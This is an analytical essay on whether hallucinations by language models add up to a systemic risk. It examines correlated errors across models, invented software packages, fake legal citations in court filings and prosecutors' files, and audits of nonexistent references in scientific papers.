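Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "can and generally do count as systemic risk" by these criteria. A wrong birthday is a local problem, and they write that even ChatGPT's false statement connecting a Norwegian man to child murder may be local if such cases remain exceptional. The risk becomes systemic when there are enough plausible falsehoods to erode trust in sources of information, including evidence in court. This is a reasonable account of how the harm would arise, but the hallucination rates they cite don't measure how far falsehoods spread or how much trust people have lost.

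Similar concerns arise inside a single organization that uses several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent's error spreads through the others, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. When one model checks another's work, it can miss the errors that both tend to make.

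### The case that errors stay local

Most hallucinations affect one answer to one person. Two hospitals that use the same chatbot have different patients and ask it different questions, so a weakness in the model will usually show up as unrelated mistakes at different times. Tests of shared failure don't capture this because every model gets the same questions. The main exceptions are questions that many people ask and software that sends the same prompt for every customer.

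Professionals also have a duty to check. Lawyers are responsible for what they file and doctors for what they sign, and other people often review their work. If three checks each independently miss 20% of errors, only 0.8% get through all three.

Error rates can also fall as models get larger. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name. The share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 38% to 18% between smaller and larger Gemma models, from 39% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 48% to 28% for Qwen.

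People's mistakes are not independent either, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and lawyers from the same treatises. The model's work should be compared with the work people would do without it. If the model makes half as many errors, a hospital may reasonably accept that more of them will coincide with other hospitals' errors.

Using accurate models may also matter more than using varied ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants. Firms were most likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest when they used recent models from different developers, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. When every firm used the same model, firms did worse than in the other markets that used models, but the applicants who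 found jobs got ones they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

A developer can also correct a shared error for all its customers at once, which nobody can do for the separate mistakes of a thousand clerks.

But the 0.8% figure in the argument about checking assumes that the three checks fail independently. If the second and third reviewers consult the same chatbot as the first, as many as 20% of the errors could get through. So both sides need to know how strongly errors are correlated, meaning how much more often they coincide than they would if they were independent.

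### Why an average rate cannot settle it

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of making a particular error. On average one hospital makes it, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared fault, but the chances that none of them or all of them make it are very different in the two cases.

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that err | 1 | 1 |
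| Chance that none err | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that six or more err | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | practically zero | 1% |

If each error harms one patient and the harms add up, the two columns are equally bad on average. The shared error harms nobody 99 times out of 100, but it is much worse if a region can cope with one failing hospital and not with 50. It is also harder to notice, because when all 100 hospitals give the same wrong dose, none stands out and the dose appears to be right.

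A hallucination rate measures how often one model fails, but not how often several models fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, looks for sets of models that are each accurate and unlikely to fail together. One case it considers is a person whom one institution's model wrongly rejects. Applying elsewhere protects that person much less if the next institution's model has the same blind spot.

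For two models, the link between error rates and shared failure is exact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

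The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims.

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.69 (the maximum possible here) | 5% | 0% |

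Neither model becomes less accurate from one row to the next, but the second goes from being an excellent check on the first to a useless one.

Choosing models from two developers may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using "probes", which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates account for about half of the overlap, and they varied so much between pairs that they outweighed the benefit of mixing families. For an institution that wants a second opinion, the second model's accuracy therefore matters more than who developed it.

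Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and "Seventy-two is smaller than sixty-one", they share an error, because the statements contradict each other. This method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

### When two models are both wrong

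The largest study of correlated errors, by Kim and colleagues, covers more than 350 models. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Helm, a Stanford project, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

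When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated link to that model, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

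Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across developers. The models that institutions most want to use are therefore the ones whose remaining errors are most alike, so progress may not solve the problem.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and two people who had studied the same subject would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. An accurate model rules out the implausible options, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. If the answer key is mistaken, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The 60% also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't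 show how often both are wrong.

A majority vote can fail to correct errors that models share, as a test on Colombian law shows. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A user also would not have known which model to believe.

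Shared errors also distort the grades that models give each other. If a judge model's own answers serve as the answer key, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong, the judge gets 20% wrong, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge gives undeserved credit on 9% of all questions. It wrongly marks the model down on the 5% where only the judge is mistaken. The judge therefore scores the model at 74%, although its true accuracy is 70%.

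Throughout their data, Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, often most for models from the same developer, and deflated the scores of more accurate ones. Tests such as AA-Omniscience avoid most of this problem by giving the judge the right answer. The problem matters more for a company that uses one chatbot to check another's work without any other source to check against.

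### How ten agents become 1.4

Correlation can also be expressed as a number of independent opinions. Suppose *N* forecasters have errors with the same variance *v*, and the correlation between any two is *r*. The variance of their average error is *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. With *M* independent forecasters it would be *v*/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

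*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Ten forecasters count as ten independent ones if their average correlation, *r*, is 0, and as only one if *r* is 1. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of the same model, across four small open models. Ten such agents count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten agents with that correlation count as about 2.2.

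They also ran simulated markets in which copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%, and accuracy stayed flat from five agents to 40. The questions had only two possible answers and came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

Part of the cause was preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model toward answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80. But a high correlation between runs also means that the model is consistent, which most users want, and software that answered the same question differently each time would not make a hospital safer.

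Larger commercial models show similar results when they act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the same formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Across three datasets, the panel scored at most 0.2 points above its best member and as much as 6.5 points below.

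Here, an answer was "wrong" if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and people themselves were divided on many of the items. The human annotators were not fully independent either, with an effective number of about four to six. This supports the point that people share errors too, but also suggests that they share fewer than the models do.

The effective number describes an average and can't show how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine that rate. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three miss the first question, and each misses one other question alone. In the second, no model misses the first question, and each pair misses a different one of the other three. In both cases, every model misses two questions and every pair shares one miss,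 so the correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

Chen then tested 67 models from 21 developers on competition mathematics. All 67 missed the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it represents only 17 problems.

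Choosing a diverse set of models can slightly reduce shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models wrote answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Pairs whose texts differed more in structure were somewhat less likely to share wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

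### Markets: when agreement helps and when it harms

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give evidence for both sides in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first ran seven models through 64 simulated trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated across models. The correlation was higher among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance in the rest.

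Next, they replaced random traders in a simulated market with copies of one model. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which falsely described the reported value as 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

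So correlated behavior makes a system more accurate when the shared information is right and less accurate when it is wrong. In this experiment, however, the false information came from outside the models, and the commentary included instructions to act on it. That is closer to a model faithfully summarizing a false document than to a model inventing something.

### Do the errors pass to people?

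*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for evidence that people take on the models' mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

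This figure probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fair comparison would measure people on the same 568 questions.

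To test whether the models influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the eventual outcome, as forecasts should when news arrives. After accounting for this movement toward the outcome, Spiro found no detectable effect of the models.

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its "after" forecasts were the first recorded from February 2023 onward, only two months after the launch, so it tested very early influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. The crowd's squared-error score was about half the best model's (lower is better), so a busy clerk with no record of forecasting has less reason than they do to overrule a chatbot.

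Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd's forecasts already tended to be too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterward the resemblance disappeared, though only 60 questions were available for that period. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, a person who consults a model is likely to have an existing mistake confirmed, and comparing forecasts from before and after ChatGPT would not reveal this.

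### Do models invent the same facts?

Multiple-choice tests give models a few wrong answers to choose from, but a model that hallucinates makes up its own from far more possibilities, so wrong models have more room to differ. The three chatbots' expansions of PGGB, for instance, were all wrong but all different. The failure was shared in the sense that asking a second model would not have produced the correct expansion. But the disagreement would have warned anyone who asked two of them, which identical wrong answers would not have done.

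Multiple choice therefore exaggerates how often models give the same wrong answer. It also hides how often they all fail, because some will guess correctly. If ten models pick at random from four options, the chance that all ten miss is only 6%, whereas ten random guesses at a stranger's birthday will almost certainly all be wrong. In Chen's test with graduate-level science questions, joint failure reappeared when the models had to write their own answers, with all of them missing the same 12.7% of questions.

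*HalluScore* (2026) measured how often pairs of models hallucinated on the same questions. The overlap was 62% to 70% for pairs within the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and models from other families. These figures don't show whether the models gave the same false answer to a question.

Invented software packages allow a stricter test. A model can generate any name, and anyone can check an official registry to see whether the package exists. Two models would almost never invent the same name by chance.

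Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. On average, 22% of the names invented by either model in a pair were invented by both. Of the 2,282 invented names, 104 were invented by all five models.

The invented names that all five models produce make up fewer than 5% of the distinct names, but they account for 2,699 of about 6,360 mentions of nonexistent packages, or 42%. Counting distinct names, as most such studies do, therefore understates how often programmers would encounter a shared error.

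Churilov suggests two ways that models from separate companies could produce the same wrong package name without any contact between the companies. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a real package by an informal name, which then ends up in every company's training data. Or the models may extend a naming convention to cases where it does not apply.

A study of Rust, a less widely used programming language, supports the idea that a common source of confusion makes shared mistakes more likely. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) separated two kinds of error among six models. In the first, the model treated a real component of an existing library as a separate package, and 55% of these errors were made by more than one model. In the second, the package name matched no such component, and only 25% of these names came from more than one model.

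Models thus seem more likely to share a misunderstanding than an invented detail. Checking against a second model should expose many made-up details, such as an arbitrary date or page number, because the second model will usually make up a different one. This check works much less well for mistakes that are common in the models' shared training data or that follow from a familiar pattern. Legal citations and journal references also follow strict patterns, but they have more parts than a package name, so models should invent identical ones less often.

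The package studies also qualify the argument that rates will fall. The lowest rate Churilov found in 2026 was 3.6%, the same as the best commercial model's in an earlier study of 2023 and 2024 models. The improvement came from open models, which averaged 22% in the earlier study, while DeepSeek's model had a rate of 4.8% in the new one. In Rust, the smallest and largest Qwen models both invented about 20% of the packages they named, although the largest was 64 times the size of the smallest. None of these five models looked up the names as it worked, which would probably have removed most of the errors.

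Invented package names meet the condition of shared failure to a considerable degree, but they are easier to catch than most errors a model makes. Looking up a name is easy, and code that depends on a nonexistent package usually fails to build, so programmers often discover the error even without checking. A citation to a nonexistent source, by contrast, looks the same as a real one until somebody searches for it.

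## Courts: invented cases in legal filings

Courts are a good test of whether institutions catch hallucinations, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to check the other's citations.

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which lawyers cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers in June 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, had expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive.

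### From one case to more than 2,300

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It held 712 decisions that December, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a count of 2,184 by October 10, 2026, and 2,334 by November 23.

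Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal, and many record only a warning or an order to explain. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not established, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track every fake citation.

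Most of the US entries in the database involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download. For 466 of the 587, the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about half of the 117 entries with a named tool, and a product sold to lawyers appears in roughly 30 to 40.

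New cases seem to be slowing. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin told her he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and largely credits better models for the decline.

The most recent figures will probably rise because some entries are added late. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found 1,264 entries for 2026 on October 19. Five weeks later, there were 1,273 for the first three quarters alone, so Charlotin must have added at least nine of those after October 19. Courts can also take months to rule, so the count lags behind filings.

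### Why the count is not a rate

Nobody can calculate how often filings written with AI contain invented cases, because the total number of such filings is unknown. That total is probably rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the count fell by 19%. If AI-assisted filings grew by half over the same period and courts caught the same share of errors, the error rate per AI-assisted filing fell by 46%. The rate might have fallen much less if judges had begun to let one fake in five pass without comment because fakes had become routine. If that happened and AI-assisted filings did not grow, the rate barely changed.

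Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for since 2023. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get, which partly explains the high American share of cases.

Some entries in such databases may not involve AI. On December 4, 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain them, but she denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not decide where they came from. A different database, Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker, listed the case among its 48 AI incidents, although its rules exclude judgments that do not determine the origin of the errors. Newsroom America's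 *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reported the discrepancy and pointed out that the lawyer's denial does not prove that AI was not used.

Charlotin's database lists a similar case, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, in which a federal court in Missouri refused to believe that typing errors and poor eyesight had produced an insurer's false citations. The court later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source.

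### A nonexistent precedent in a prosecutor's file

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offense he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision cited *R v J* three times. This was supposedly a Court of Appeal case from 2024, but no such case exists. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later, and the citation stayed in the file.

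The boy's lawyers discovered that the cited case did not exist after the CPS sent them the record on October 7, less than two weeks before a High Court hearing. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reconstructs these events from the judgment. The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, but the boy's lawyers argued that this decision did not contain her legal propositions either.

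The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. They considered whether the principles in her record were wrong in law, whatever source she had given for them. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and that the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others.

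The judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer in a web search, while the CPS said only that the error came from legal research on the internet.

Earlier, in an extradition case, the CPS cited two invented cases in its grounds for opposing an appeal, and junior counsel repeated them in a second document. Nobody noticed them when the court was deciding whether to let the appeal go ahead, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court*. Junior counsel later raised doubts internally, shortly before the other side did, Legal Futures reports. Managers reviewed 78 other cases by the lawyer responsible and found no similar problem. The errors did not affect the judgment, but the judge put them on record because they might have had "serious consequences" in other circumstances, the Law Gazette reports.

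The opposing lawyers checked in both cases. But the boy's lawyers could not do so until they had seen the CPS's internal record, and by then the decision had stood for more than five months.

British figures are also incomplete. The barrister Matthew Lee announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. He told the *Guardian* that the real number could be much higher, since lower courts leave many of their rulings unpublished.

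### Mississippi: both sides cite invented cases

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* is a contract dispute over a lawyer's fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a Mississippi lawyer as local counsel. Both lead lawyers used AI and filed invented citations.

The court found the errors itself. In November 2025 it "was unable to locate certain legal authorities" cited in the briefs, according to the order quoted in ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Press accounts mention no objection from either side to the other's citations.

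The Mississippi Free Press (2026) describes several safeguards that had already failed by then. Neither local lawyer used AI or checked the sources in the briefs filed under their names. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm that required lawyers to verify AI output. Judge Sharion Aycock found that this lawyer knew the firm's research software was not designed to produce Mississippi case law. The plaintiff's lead lawyer testified in January 2026 that she had not known AI could invent sources. Two months after apologizing to the court, she submitted more hallucinated material in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

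In June, Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. She also barred the two lead lawyers from practicing in the district for two years.

The local lawyers relied on the lead lawyers instead of checking independently, so their review added almost nothing.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

Searching for a case by name does not show whether a brief describes it correctly. Demir reports that on October 19, 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim it was cited for. Many entries contain both invented and misdescribed cases. Misdescribed cases are harder to find, so the database probably misses more of them.

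Even a lawyer who knows about such an error may not fix it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and not verified the citations. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants had to object again, and the lawyer had to pay $2,500.

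Research tools built for lawyers were supposed to prevent such errors by retrieving real legal documents before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of them: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They published their 202 questions before testing. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

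They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question or gave no citations for its main claims. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
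|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | about 17% | over 60% | over 40% |

Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when answering without retrieving sources.

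Many of the errors involved real sources. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case decided by another judge. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider errors involving real sources potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

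These rates describe old products and deliberately varied questions, so they are a poor estimate of what a lawyer would encounter today. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urges caution for that reason. But the problem has not disappeared. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

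Newer tests cover models more often than commercial legal products. Demir cites *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These results make it harder to attribute the fall in court cases involving invented citations to better models, although lawyers now have newer models and tools that can search.

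Demir's own test measures how models respond when the right authority is missing. Each question gives a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, and the model must choose which of several holdings, or legal rulings, the case is cited for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may do better.

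Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a model from Perplexity agreed, that figure fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions people would have had to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### The five conditions in court

Legal research meets the wide-reach condition for systemic risk. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have historically shared almost the whole US market. The Westlaw tool they tested appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. A survey cited by Hicks found that most legal professionals also use general-purpose AI at work.

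The evidence for shared failure is weaker. The court reports described here do not show unrelated lawyers citing the same invented case. Models are more likely to misread a holding in the same way. In Demir's test, the second model picked the same wrong holding as Gemini in about half of the questions Gemini got wrong. The multiple-choice format makes such agreement more likely, but a lawyer who asks a second chatbot whether a case supports an argument is asking a similar question.

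Checking is strongest when both sides have competent lawyers with time to read the filings, and weaker when one side has no lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut lawyer cited three invented cases against a self-represented opponent. The judge wrote that nobody on the other side could point out the fakes, so the court had to investigate them itself. The court fined the lawyer $500.

People without lawyers may also get worse answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they describe their problems in everyday language or start from a mistaken idea of the law, which a model may accept and build on. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. If neither side has a lawyer, only the judge is left to check the citations. Courts have often been lenient with litigants who represent themselves. In 2025 London's Court of Appeal accepted that a mother who had cited nonexistent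 authorities in a family case did not intend to mislead, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025).

A false authority in a judge's order is more serious than one in a lawyer's filing, because the order binds the parties and other lawyers may cite it. Charlotin lists a Colombian case, with AI use implied, in which the Supreme Court quashed an order containing two false quotations from case law. American lawyers often draft proposed orders for judges to sign, and if a judge signs one without reading it, any false authority in it becomes part of the court's order. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) mentions false authority in such drafts.

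The extradition case shows an error spreading between documents, but none of these cases shows a later court following an invented precedent. However, judgments that expose invented cases also repeat their names. The editors of a legal database kept the invented citations in one Tennessee decision as part of the official record, but removed the links and added a warning. A research tool that retrieved the passage without the warning could present an invented case as real.

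Courts can usually reverse an error once someone finds it. The Nebraska court struck the false citations and the arguments that depended on them, and the Colombian order was overturned on review. An error found late is harder to undo, because the parties may have already settled or missed the deadline to appeal.

### Rules and sanctions

US federal courts could already use Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to address invented cases. Under this rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered adding a certification about AI and decided against it.

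Several states have gone further. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes another state's new rule, which requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement matters because checking only that a case exists would miss real cases that are misdescribed.

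England's High Court set out a similar duty in June 2025, in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*. Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if a colleague did it. Possible penalties range from public admonishment to contempt of court and referral to the police.

Most American penalties are smaller. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than $1. The median of these payments was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts can include legal fees as well as fines. As in Delaware, the correction in *Couvrette* deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, which the court called a coverup.

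Judges tend to punish evasion more than the original mistake. According to Steptoe, in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after they defended invented cases as typos. The court wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty. This gives lawyers a reason to correct errors quickly, but they face no penalty for an invented case that nobody has noticed.

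There is little evidence that the rules or sanctions reduce errors. Cases involving US lawyers rose sharply for three years after the *Mata* fine, and the Mississippi lawyer repeated her mistake while awaiting punishment for the first one. The *Guardian* dates the CPS's admission in the extradition case to February 2026, two months before another CPS prosecutor relied on *R v J*, although Rose dates the admission to July. Professional discipline can't deter people without lawyers, who account for 59% of the US entries. Sanctions may have contributed to the decline during 2026, but models also improved over that period, and nobody has separated the two effects.

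A court could measure the effect of a rule change by checking every citation in random samples of filings from before and after it. This would also supply the missing rate. Free tools of the kind Hicks describes could find the invented cases with little effort, but people would still have to read the real ones.

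## Science: references to papers that do not exist

Charlotin's count of court decisions can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI. Researchers can calculate a rate for scientific papers by downloading millions of them, counting the references and having software look each one up, since checking whether a cited paper exists requires no knowledge of the subject. In May 2026 two teams published audits on this scale. Both found a steep rise in invented references, but their rates for biomedical papers differ by a factor of about 20.

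### 111 million references

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), which post papers before peer review. The rest were a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical journal articles.

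The team looked for references whose titles matched no known work:

1. Software searched for each title in an index built from two large research catalogs, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which left 1.54%.
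4. A Google Scholar search cleared some of those. A reference passed if a record clearly matched it, or if several other papers cited a work with the same title.

Some of the unmatched references were real works that had garbled titles or were missing from the databases, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any single reference as hallucinated. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers treated that earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

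By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That comes to about 12,700 references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The data stop in August, so the estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 assumes that the trends continued to the end of the year.

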